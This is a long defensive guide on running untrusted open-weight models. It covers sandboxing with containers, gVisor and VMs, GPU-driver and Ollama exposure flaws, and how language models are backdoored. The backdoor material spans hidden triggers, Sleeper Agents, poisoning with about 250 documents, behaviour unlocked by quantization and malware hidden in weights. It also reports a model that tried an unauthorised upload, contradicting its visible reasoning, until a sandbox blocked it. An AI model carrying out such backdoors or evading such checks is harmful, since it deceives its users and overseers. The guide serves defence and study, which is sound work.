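| Separate user account | The internet, the GPU, the kernel, other servers on the machine, and files open to all accounts | Minutes to set up, no loss of speed | Safetensors weights from a verified developer, with no custom code |
| Container | The kernel, plus any GPU, folder or network that the user shares with it | An hour or two to learn, almost no loss of speed | Safetensors weights from a less familiar publisher |
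| Container with gVisor | The GPU driver, and any shared folder or network | Some extra setup, usually little loss of speed, limited choice of GPUs | Custom code or pickle files that the researcher has reviewed |
| Virtual machine with its own GPU | The GPU and any shared folder or network, and the host if the software separating them has a flaw | A spare GPU and perhaps a day's work | Code too long or obscure to review |
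| Separate computer | Everything on that computer and on any network it joins | Another computer | Files that the researcher believes are malicious |

### What each level adds

Running code in a second user account keeps it away from the researcher's SSH keys and saved passwords, as long as other accounts can't open the researcher's home folder. Some Linux systems let them, but `chmod 700 ~` removes that access. Code in the second account can still send data over the internet and connect to any server on the same machine, including one that accepts only local connections.

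A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, and by default shows it none of the user's files. But the container relies on the host's kernel. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, a guide for the company's Kubernetes service, warns that the software that starts containers often has privileged access to the host, and that a flaw in it or in the kernel could let code escape the container. iThome's *容器逃逸* reports that in June 2026 CISA warned of active attacks through CVE-2022-0492, a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for four years. Anyone who relies on containers should install kernel updates promptly and restart the computer afterwards.

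gVisor adds a layer between the container and the kernel. It is an ordinary program that reimplements most of the kernel's functions. The container's requests go to gVisor, which makes only limited use of the real kernel, so many kernel flaws are out of the container's reach. According to Google Cloud, a gVisor container starts in less than 200 milliseconds. Perot (2023), in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*, a post on the project's website, expects little slowdown for machine learning, because most data travels between the program and the GPU through shared memory, where gVisor does no extra work. Perot gives no measurements. Programs that make many small reads and writes do lose speed, and Google Cloud recommends virtual machines for those.

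A virtual machine has its own kernel, so to reach the host, malicious code has to exploit a flaw in the virtualisation software or in the parts of the host's kernel that serve it. Giving a virtual machine access to a GPU is difficult. Google Cloud's small virtual machines start in one to two seconds and need only 130 MiB of extra memory each, but they can't use a GPU. Elsewhere, a user can hand a whole graphics card to a virtual machine, which is called GPU passthrough. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes how to do this in Docker Sandboxes, a feature Docker still calls experimental. The host must be an x86-64 Linux computer with a GPU that nothing else is using, which rules out a laptop with one graphics card. The user has to change a BIOS setting, load two kernel modules and build a package of driver files, then rebuild the package after every upgrade of Docker Sandboxes.

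Virtual machines also have flaws. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes one that the researcher Paulos Yibelo found during a security contest held by the cloud company Vercel. Code in a virtual machine could send specially made network packets and read about 32 bytes of the host's memory with each one, the length of many encryption keys. Yibelo demonstrated this on Vercel's live service, and on his own machines he also took control of the host. Nobody has reported a real attack, and the kernel's developers have published a fix. Because the attack needed network packets, a virtual machine with no network card would probably have been safe from it.

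Shared folders are another weak point. Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports two flaws, one rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, that let malicious code in Docker Sandboxes reach outside the folder shared with the host. Docker fixed both in version 0.42.0 on September 7 and told users who couldn't update not to share writable folders. Giving a virtual machine its weights on a read-only virtual disk is safer than using a shared folder.

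A separate computer avoids all of these flaws if it holds no credentials and stays off the network that other machines use. Renting one from a cloud company is cheaper than buying one, and the researcher can delete it afterwards. But on many cloud services, any program on the machine can retrieve information about it from an internal address, 169.254.169.254, sometimes including credentials for the cloud account. Google Cloud recommends blocking untrusted programs from reaching this address.

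A researcher can also use different levels of isolation for different steps. Converting a pickle file to safetensors doesn't need a GPU, so an ordinary virtual machine is enough, without the trouble of GPU passthrough. The converted weights can then run on the GPU in a container.

### Why a GPU weakens a container

Programs use a GPU through its driver, part of which runs inside the host's kernel. An ordinary container can't reach the driver. To give it access, most people use the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs with administrator rights on the host and connects each new container to the driver's files and devices. An attacker in the container can then also attack the toolkit and the driver.

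The toolkit has had a serious flaw in each of the last three years.

| Flaw | Possible effect | Versions affected | Complete fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | A malicious container image reaches the host's files | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A malicious container image takes full control of the host | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | An attacker runs code, gains extra privileges and alters data | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

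Nvidia had to fix the first flaw twice. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists versions up to 1.16.1 as affected, but the security company Wiz later found a way around the first fix. Nvidia numbered the bypass CVE-2025-23359 and closed it in 1.17.4. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the 2025 flaw, which Wiz also discovered. According to GCVE, CISA assessed that flaw in July 2025 and listed no known exploitation, but rated the possible technical impact as "total". The third flaw appeared on July 1, 2026, with a severity of 8.5, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no workaround, so the only remedy is to update. The command `nvidia-ctk --version` shows the installed version.

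An attacker could exploit the 2024 and 2025 flaws only by getting the victim to start a malicious container image. A researcher who built the image from official software and brought in the untrusted model only as data files would probably have avoided both flaws, even with an old toolkit. This is a good reason to refuse a ready-made image from the model's publisher.

The driver may be the harder problem. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* reports that NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center, disclosed on December 6, 2026 that an attacker had used a flaw in an Nvidia driver to get into a container. The company later found malicious code on some of the hosts that run customers' virtual machines. It hasn't said which flaw the attacker used or how the code got from the container to the hosts, so the case doesn't prove that the attacker escaped the container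 through the driver.

gVisor helps only partly here. Perot explains that the driver and the hardware, not gVisor, have to keep programs on the GPU apart. Google Cloud likewise says that gVisor doesn't stop every attack on Nvidia's driver, although it still protects the rest of the kernel, and advises against sharing one GPU between sandboxed programs by giving them turns. Wiz concludes that containers shouldn't be the only barrier and recommends at least one stronger one, such as a virtual machine. For a university server that several groups share, that advice is sound. On a personal workstation with nothing valuable on it, an up-to-date container with gVisor is a reasonable compromise.

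### Downloading and loading in two stages

A model can load without an internet connection if all its files are on disk, so the researcher can run a stranger's code only where it has no internet access.

Stage 1 has network access, but nothing loads the model.

1. Build a container image with Python, PyTorch and the other software, all from official sources. Don't run the model's own setup script during the build, since Perot notes that gVisor doesn't cover that step.
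2. Download the pinned revision with `hf download ACCOUNT/MODEL --revision COMMIT --local-dir /srv/models/example`. The command copies the files without loading them.
3. Check the hashes and any signature, read the configuration, code and chat template, and scan any pickle files.

Some developers require users to log in before downloading. In that case, the researcher should create a read-only access token and use it only in this stage.

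Stage 2 loads the model in a new container with no network. With Docker and gVisor, the command could look like this:

```bash
docker run --rm -it --runtime=runsc --gpus device=0 \
  --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --user 10001:10001 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 64g --pids-limit 512 \
  -v /srv/models/example:/model:ro \
  -e HOME=/tmp -e HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 \
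  my-image bash
```

The container can read only one host folder, `/model`, and can't change it. It can write only to `/tmp`, which is in memory and disappears when the container stops. `--cap-drop` removes special administrator powers, and `--security-opt` stops programs from regaining them. The limits on memory and processes keep a faulty or malicious program from freezing the computer. `--network none` blocks network access. `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` only tells Hugging Face's libraries not to look for updates, and malicious code can ignore it.

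With the network off, some models will fail to load because they need a file that isn't there. The error may reveal that the configuration refers to code in a second repository. The researcher should return to stage 1 to inspect the missing file and download it there, and shouldn't turn the network on, even for just the first run. Blocking network access would also have stopped the Transformers flaw CVE-2026-4372 from fetching a stranger's package. An agent that has to browse the web needs a filtered connection.

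To save results without sharing a writable folder, the researcher can leave out `-it`, replace `bash` with the command for the experiment, and add `> results.txt` at the end. The output then goes to a text file on the host.

The same procedure works in a virtual machine. The researcher removes the machine's virtual network card before loading the model, attaches the weights as a read-only disk, and restores a clean snapshot afterwards.

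### Confirming that each restriction holds

A misspelt option or an old script can leave a container open without any warning. Testing the restrictions takes about ten minutes and is best done before loading the model, when no untrusted code has run yet.

| Restriction | Test inside the container | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| No network | `python -c "import socket; socket.create_connection(('1.1.1.1', 443), 5)"` | An error |
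| Read-only weights | `touch /model/test` | "Read-only file system" |
| No home directory | `find / -name marker-4827 2>/dev/null` | No output |
| No credentials | `env` | No tokens, keys or passwords |
| No control of Docker | `ls /var/run/docker.sock` | "No such file or directory" |
| Disposable disk | Create `/tmp/test`, leave, start again and look for it | The file is gone |
| gVisor active | `dmesg` | First line contains "Starting gVisor" |
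| Only one GPU | `nvidia-smi -L` | One card |

Two of the tests need preparation. Before testing the home directory, the researcher creates an empty file called `marker-4827` in the real home folder on the host. If the search finds it, the container has access to files it shouldn't. To check the network test, the researcher also runs the same line in a container without `--network none`, where it should succeed. If it fails there too, the error might come from the university's firewall, which could let other traffic through. The test uses a numerical address because a failed name lookup doesn't prove that connections are impossible.

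The Docker socket is the file through which programs send commands to Docker. The setups in some tutorials share it with a container for convenience, but a program that can use it can start another container with access to the whole host.

After the session, the researcher can rehash the weights on the host and compare the results with the hashes from the day of the download. A difference would mean that the weights changed despite the read-only setting.

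### Ollama servers open to the internet

Many researchers run models through a local model server such as Ollama. Strangers who can reach the server can attack it, even if its owner has chosen every model carefully. Two flaws in Ollama showed how much attackers could obtain.

CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) warned that an attacker who could upload a model to Ollama could use a malformed GGUF file to read parts of the server's memory and send them elsewhere. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5757* lists version 0.13.5 as affected by this flaw. When the center published its warning on April 22, 2026, it had been trying to reach Ollama's developers since February without success, and there was no fix. The center advised users to restrict or disable uploads, accept only models from verifiable sources, and keep servers on local or trusted networks.

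On May 5, Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) described a very similar flaw, CVE-2026-7482. The leaked memory could contain access keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. If programmers had connected a coding agent to the server, the leak could also include files the agent had read. The Hacker News reports that version 0.17.1 fixes this flaw. The two descriptions overlap so much that the update may fix both flaws, but the center's April warning doesn't name a safe version, so its advice about uploads still applies.

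Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed to the internet. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) repeats Cyera's number, so it isn't independent confirmation. Other counts are much lower. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) found 12,269 servers in February that anyone could use without logging in. Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 on November 10. The three probably count different things, and Cyera's advisory doesn't explain its method. It is safe to conclude that thousands of servers are open, but 300,000 may be far too high.

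Rapid7 also found signs of access by strangers in the model lists of 4,209 of these servers, or 54.8%. Some lists contained names that an intruder had apparently added as markers, and 1,817 servers had loaded a model from a bare internet address. On 55 servers, model names contained encoded paths to password files and similar targets. These paths show which files the intruders were after but don't establish that they obtained them.

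Attackers quickly find newly opened servers. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated Ollama and two other model servers. The first malicious request came within five hours, and in four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Only about 6% of the addresses sent requests to generate anything. Most requests were queries about which models and versions the server had.

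### Closing a local model server

Cyera writes that Ollama accepts connections from any network by default, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* and Cornelißen both say that a default installation listens only on the local machine. Docker may explain the disagreement, because Ollama's own Docker example uses the option `-p 11434:11434`, which makes the server reachable from other computers. Blocking the port with `ufw`, a common Linux firewall tool, doesn't prevent this access because Docker routes the traffic around it.

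The safest way to run an untrusted model is to put both the server and the program that sends it questions inside the container from stage 2, so that neither needs a network. Researchers who need to connect from outside the container should take these precautions.

1. Listen only on the local machine. For Ollama in Docker, use `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434`. Without Docker, make sure that nobody has set `OLLAMA_HOST` to `0.0.0.0`. Docker should be version 28.0.0 or later, since earlier ones can leave the port open to computers on the same local network.
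2. Require a login for access from another computer. Ollama has none, and LeakIX reports that its developers don't plan to add one. A VPN or a web proxy with a password can supply it. For a single user, an SSH tunnel is simpler: `ssh -L 11434:127.0.0.1:11434 USER@SERVER` forwards the port through an ordinary SSH login.
3. Block outgoing connections that the server doesn't need, so that an intruder can't make it fetch a model or send one away.
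4. Set `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` if all the models are local. Otherwise strangers who reach the server may be able to run Ollama's paid cloud models on the owner's account.

Proxies need to be tested separately. Cornelißen points out that the sample configuration for the web server nginx in Ollama's documentation only forwards requests and doesn't require a password. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a September scan found 36,769 exposed AI servers of various kinds, only 2% of which required a login.

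A login is useful even on a server that no other computer can reach, because a web browser on the same machine can still reach it. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a flaw in NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for running agents. NemoClaw set up an Ollama server without a login, so a malicious web page could make the victim's browser send it commands and plant lasting instructions in the model. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that Nvidia fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-65105, in August.

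Other model servers need the same care. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports a flaw in an optional part of llama.cpp that spreads a model over several computers. Anyone who could reach that part could run code on the server. The flaw has a severity of 9.8, and build b12658 fixes it.

To see whether an Ollama server is open to the internet, its owner can connect a laptop to a phone's mobile data, without a VPN, and run `curl -m 5 http://PUBLIC-ADDRESS:11434/api/tags`. If the reply contains the word `models`, anyone on the internet can use the server. No reply is a good sign but not proof that the server is closed, since it may be reachable through another port, an IPv6 address or a forgotten tunnel. Some programs create such tunnels themselves. The image generator in Perot's example uses the `--share` option, which gives the program a public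 web address for 72 hours.

### What stays exposed inside the container

Malicious code in a container can read everything else the researcher puts there. Suppose a sociologist adds 500 interview transcripts for a model to summarise. With the network off, the code can't send them anywhere, but it can hide pieces of them in the output, which the sociologist may later publish or open on a connected computer. It is best to include only the transcripts the task needs, remove names from them, share them read-only, and use a new container for each model. Output should be copied out of the container as plain text. A notebook or pickle file from the container is as untrusted as the model, and opening it on the host could undo the isolation.

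Isolation also does not make the model's answers more reliable. A model trained to misjudge texts about a certain company will misjudge them just as often on a computer that has never been online, and the researcher will still copy the wrong labels into the dataset.

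## What altered weights and hidden triggers can do

People call a model "poisoned" or "backdoored" for at least five different reasons, and each needs its own precautions.

| Alteration | What someone changed | When a user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Openly removed refusals | The weights, so that the model stops refusing requests | At once, since the publisher advertises the change |
| Edited fact | Some of the weights, so that the model gives one false answer | On asking about that fact and knowing the right answer |
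| Hidden trigger | The weights, so that a certain input switches the model to planted behaviour | Only when the input contains the trigger |
| Delayed behaviour | The weights, so that the planted behaviour appears after quantization or further training | Only after that step |
| Stored malware | Some of the weights, which now hold the bytes of a harmful program | Probably never, from the model's answers |

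An altered chat template can have the same effect as a hidden trigger, but it leaves the weights unchanged.

### Removed refusals and edited facts

Models modified not to refuse requests are common on Hugging Face. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 with "abliterated" in their names, some with millions of downloads. Abliteration removes the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed in 2024 that this works on 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and has little effect on their other abilities.

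A model published with its refusals openly removed may also contain a hidden trigger. Comparing its weights with the original's can't show whether somebody added one, because the two files are expected to differ. A safety team that needs a model without refusals can avoid this doubt by altering verified weights itself.

The best-known example of an edited fact is PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration by Mithril Security. The company changed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon, and uploaded it under an account name one letter away from the real developer's. The model otherwise behaved almost exactly like the original. Mithril Security was demonstrating a risk and announced what it had done, though AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites the case as proof that such attacks have happened "in the wild".

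### Hidden triggers and *Sleeper Agents*

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a model with a hidden trigger has in effect learned a conditional instruction during training, so the backdoor contains no malicious code for a malware scanner to find.

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere made the problem widely known with *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They trained some of Anthropic's models to behave normally until a certain cue appeared in the prompt, and then, for example, to write code with security flaws. They then tried to remove the behaviour with fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training (which uses inputs meant to provoke bad ones). The planted behaviour could survive all three, according to the summary in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*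 (2026), from a US government research programme.

Newer demonstrations involve agents and sometimes take less work. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports that Microsoft researchers planted a trigger in November 2026 by changing a handful of inactive neurons. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make a coding agent run an attacker's commands.

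### What 250 documents can do

Anyone who publishes an altered model controls its weights completely. A stranger might also plant a trigger in an honest developer's model by putting poisoned documents on the web, where developers collect training text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a hidden trigger in a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 generally were not.

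Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, which would be a huge amount for a large model. The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. Models of this size saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but the extra text didn't dilute the effect.

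The planted behaviour was very narrow. When the trigger appeared, the model produced gibberish, which a user would notice immediately. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the trigger would survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly notes that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

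Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the total number of examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. A researcher who fine-tunes a clean model on a stranger's dataset can therefore plant a trigger without knowing it, however large the dataset is.

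A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a much more dangerous behaviour. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. When the trigger was present, the agents could issue a command to download and run an attacker's script. They never did so on ordinary test prompts, and they scored about as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability.

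At 0.1%, there were 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. The attack still sometimes worked on the largest model at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the earlier study. This makes the 250-document result more worrying than it was in 2025, although a 4-billion-parameter agent is still far smaller than the leading models.

### Whether later training removes a trigger

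Experiments since *Sleeper Agents* have given mixed results. Souly and colleagues took two models with a language-switching trigger and briefly trained them in a way meant to resemble safety training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues planted triggers during fine-tuning, then trained the models on clean examples of preferred and rejected answers. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) followed triggers in coding agents through ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

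| Study | Models | Planted behaviour | How often the trigger worked after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters | Answering in German | Below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, almost never for Pythia |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Four models, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | Complying with harmful requests | Almost never |
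| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* | Coding agents, 7 and 30 billion parameters | Sending out credentials | 20% (7 billion) and 8% (30 billion) |
| Hu and colleagues | Command-line agents, 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters | Running an attacker's script | 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of prompts, in at least one of 32 attempts |

The last row uses a stricter test, in which even one success in 32 attempts counts. Hu and colleagues chose it because a working agent may encounter a trigger many times. They also tried a second type of trigger, which worked on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model.

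The type of later training probably explains much of the remaining difference. In the first two studies, it taught the models to answer in English or to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposed the planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues' clean training included some safety examples but mostly taught the agents to use a command line, and little in it would have discouraged the planted command. A researcher who doesn't know what behaviour to look for can't choose training examples that oppose it.

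A trigger that has stopped working may also still be in the model. In some of Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, poisoned preference data that had little effect on its own revived a trigger that clean training would have suppressed. Attackers can also design triggers to survive later training. In the coding-agent study, one such trigger still worked 76% of the time in the smaller model, compared with 20% for an ordinary trigger. Fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean data may therefore weaken a trigger, but it doesn't dependably remove it.

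### Behaviour that appears after quantization or further training

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, so many slightly different full-precision models become the same quantized model. This lets an attacker publish well-behaved weights that turn harmful when someone else quantizes them.

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that this works with nine common types of GGUF quantization. They altered two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The table shows the results with a popular 4-bit type for three versions of the Llama model, each altered for a different purpose.

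| Measure | Original model | Altered model, full precision | Same altered model, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Replies that mention a planted brand name | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

In the first row, the altered model wrote safer code than the original before quantization, so a test at full precision would have made it look like an improvement. The team also altered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on which 8.0% of jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) succeeded. After quantization, 93.7% succeeded.

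Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them largely undid the insecure coding. But the right amount of noise varied by model, and too much made the answers worse. Researchers should therefore test the exact quantized file they plan to use, whoever made it.

Further training can also bring out planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models rarely ran the attacker's command after their first stage of training, because they hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. They began to run it when clean fine-tuning taught them that format. Researchers who test a downloaded base model before fine-tuning it should therefore test it again afterwards. Behaviour can also depend on the hardware. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes weights that stayed harmless on an Nvidia graphics card but ran a command on an Apple computer, because of differences in how the two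 devices round numbers.

### Malware stored in the weights

Weight files are large enough for an attacker to hide malware in them. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) replaced part of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, with the bytes of real malware. The 178 MB model could hold 36.9 MB of malware and lose no more than 1% of its accuracy. They uploaded some of their altered models to VirusTotal, which scanned them with 58 antivirus programs, and none found anything suspicious.

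Malware hidden in a model's weights does nothing until another program extracts, reassembles and runs it, because a loader treats the hidden bytes as ordinary numbers. An attacker who can run such a program on the researcher's machine has already broken in, and the model is only an inconspicuous way to deliver more malware. In a downloaded repository, the extracting program would most likely be in the custom Python code or a setup script, so refusing to run either removes most of the danger. Wang and colleagues add that fine-tuning, pruning or compressing a model can break the hidden program.

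### Extra operations in the computation graph

Besides its weights, a network has a computation graph, which lists the operations to perform on them, such as multiplications and additions, and their order. An attacker can add operations that detect a pattern in the input and change the output when it appears. Egashira and colleagues list this among the established kinds of backdoor attack. The weights can be identical to the original model's, so comparing them won't reveal the change, and ordinary fine-tuning leaves the added operations in place.

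Only some formats can carry such a backdoor.

| Format | Where the graph comes from | Can the file carry added operations? |
|---|---|---|
| ONNX, TensorFlow SavedModel, Keras, TorchScript (a PyTorch format) | The file | Yes |
| Pickle file with a complete PyTorch model | The file and the Python code it refers to | Yes |
| Safetensors | The loading library, or custom code in the repository | No, but the custom code can |
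| GGUF | The program that runs the model, such as llama.cpp | No |

The safest course is to load safetensors weights with the library's own version of the network. A researcher who needs an ONNX file can export one from verified weights instead of downloading a stranger's.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code

A model can also react to particular words without anyone having planned it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter open-weight model, so filters on DeepSeek's website or app can't have affected the results.

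CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks, each with 121 descriptions of the customer, and repeated every prompt five times. Another language model judged the answers, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the cases that a person also checked. When the prompt didn't describe the customer, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs had serious flaws, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure, and DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong.

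Chance may account for part of the Tibet figure. Each description produced 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 programs, and the baseline is about 48 if it also comes from 250. If the programs are independent, that gap of 20 is about twice the typical random variation, and a few gaps that large would appear by chance among 120 comparisons. But chance doesn't easily explain why the effects were concentrated on politically sensitive subjects, or why a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers also showed them, often more strongly.

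CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese content rules taught it to associate the groups with something bad, and that this association spread to its coding. The size of the effect fits an accident better than a planted trigger, because triggers planted in experiments often make a behaviour that almost never happened happen most of the time, whereas here a common fault became somewhat more common. But an attacker could plant a weak effect to avoid notice, and CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause.

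The customer gets insecure code either way. Researchers can reduce the risk by leaving irrelevant details about people and places out of coding prompts, and by reviewing the code as carefully as they would a stranger's.

### Whether anyone has found a covert trigger

Some publicly distributed language models have triggers deliberately built into their weights. The Gaperon models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, are on Hugging Face and switch to French or German when given certain inputs. Their triggers are publicly known, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) and *LLM Forensics* (2026) both use the models to study how triggers work. *LLM Forensics* describes the behaviour as controlled and harmless.

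As of early December 2026, no one seems to have confirmed a covert, malicious trigger in the weights of a public language model. Düzgün's November scan of Hugging Face could not have found one.

The most suspicious recent case involved Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Wes (2026) recounts in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the AI company Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting attacks. It tried to upload a test string to an address on Alibaba's cloud service, although it had written in its visible reasoning that it would not use tools. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection. When the security company Check Point repeated the test, the destinations varied, which may fit a model inventing plausible addresses better than one following a planted instruction. Nobody has established that Alibaba or anyone else planted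 the behaviour.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that triggers are rare, because ordinary use seldom reveals one. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a hidden trigger, and a year of normal use would expose 10% of these triggers. If a model gets through the year without incident, the chance that it has a trigger falls only from 0.10% to 0.09%. If a model does misbehave, investigators still have to find the input that caused it and show that somebody planted the response, which is hard to do from the weights alone.

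A better reason to think such attacks are uncommon is that criminals can already steal passwords with a fake repository or a short script, which takes less skill and pays sooner than a hidden trigger that may never be activated. That argument applies less to an attacker with a specific target, such as a laboratory whose agents hold valuable credentials. It is also weaker for a converted or "uncensored" copy that hardly anyone has examined than for a popular model that thousands of people have studied.

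## Testing a model for altered behaviour

The best way to test for altered weights is to compare them with the originals, because a comparison works whatever the alteration does and whatever triggers it. Without a trustworthy original, the researcher has to look for altered behaviour using test prompts, tools that try to reconstruct a hidden trigger, or measurements of the model's internal activity. These methods can reveal a problem but can't prove that a model has none.

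### Comparing weights with an official release

If a file's hash matches the developer's, there is nothing more to compare. But an honest copy can have a different hash, for instance because someone converted it from pickle or split it into different shards. The researcher can then compare the arrays one by one. For two safetensors files, a short script is enough:

```python
from safetensors import safe_open

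with safe_open("official.safetensors", framework="pt") as a, \
     safe_open("copy.safetensors", framework="pt") as b:
    assert set(a.keys()) == set(b.keys()), "different arrays"
    for name in a.keys():
        x, y = a.get_tensor(name), b.get_tensor(name)
        if x.dtype != y.dtype or x.shape != y.shape or not x.equal(y):
            print("differs:", name)
```

The script doesn't run the model or need a GPU. For a model with several shards, it has to look up each array in the right file. If it finishes without printing anything, the weights are the developer's, though the chat template and the other files still need checking.

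If some arrays differ, how to interpret the differences depends on what the publisher claims to have done. A copy described as unmodified should have no differences. A fine-tuned model may differ from its base in almost every array, so the comparison can't reveal a hidden trigger. Some publishers release their changes as an adapter, a small file of adjustments to a base model. Applying the adapter to verified base weights rules out changes outside the adapter, but the adapter itself can contain a trigger.

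To check a quantized copy, the researcher can repeat the conversion that the publisher claims to have used. An exact match is strong evidence that the copy was made as claimed, but Liu and Tsai found that few publishers record enough settings to make one likely. A rougher check is to expand the quantized weights back to full precision and subtract the originals. Rounding should leave small differences throughout the model, so a layer with much larger differences than other layers stored at the same precision deserves a closer look. Small differences don't rule out tampering, because the quantization attack by Egashira and colleagues showed that differences the size of rounding errors can separate a well-behaved model from a harmful one.

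### What test prompts can show

Researchers should test the model with the exact file, chat template and settings they plan to use. Most of the prompts should resemble the planned work. It also helps to repeat some of them with one detail changed, such as the date, the language or the customer's name, and to run the same prompts through a trusted related model if there is one. A change in behaviour that appears only in the untrusted model is worth investigating.

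A simple calculation shows how much a clean result is worth. If a model misbehaves on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* randomly chosen prompts all produce normal answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 3,000 prompts, this chance falls to 5% when

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

If a model gives clean answers to all 3,000 test prompts, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that its rate of bad behaviour is below about 0.1% for prompts of that kind. For other sample sizes, if every answer is clean, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts.

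The limit to "prompts of that kind" matters because an attacker will normally choose a trigger that ordinary prompts don't contain. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains it, a test with 3,000 prompts has a 0.3% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would take about three million prompts.

Guessing the trigger is even less practical. A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has 150,000³, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁵, possible three-token triggers. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 107,000 years.

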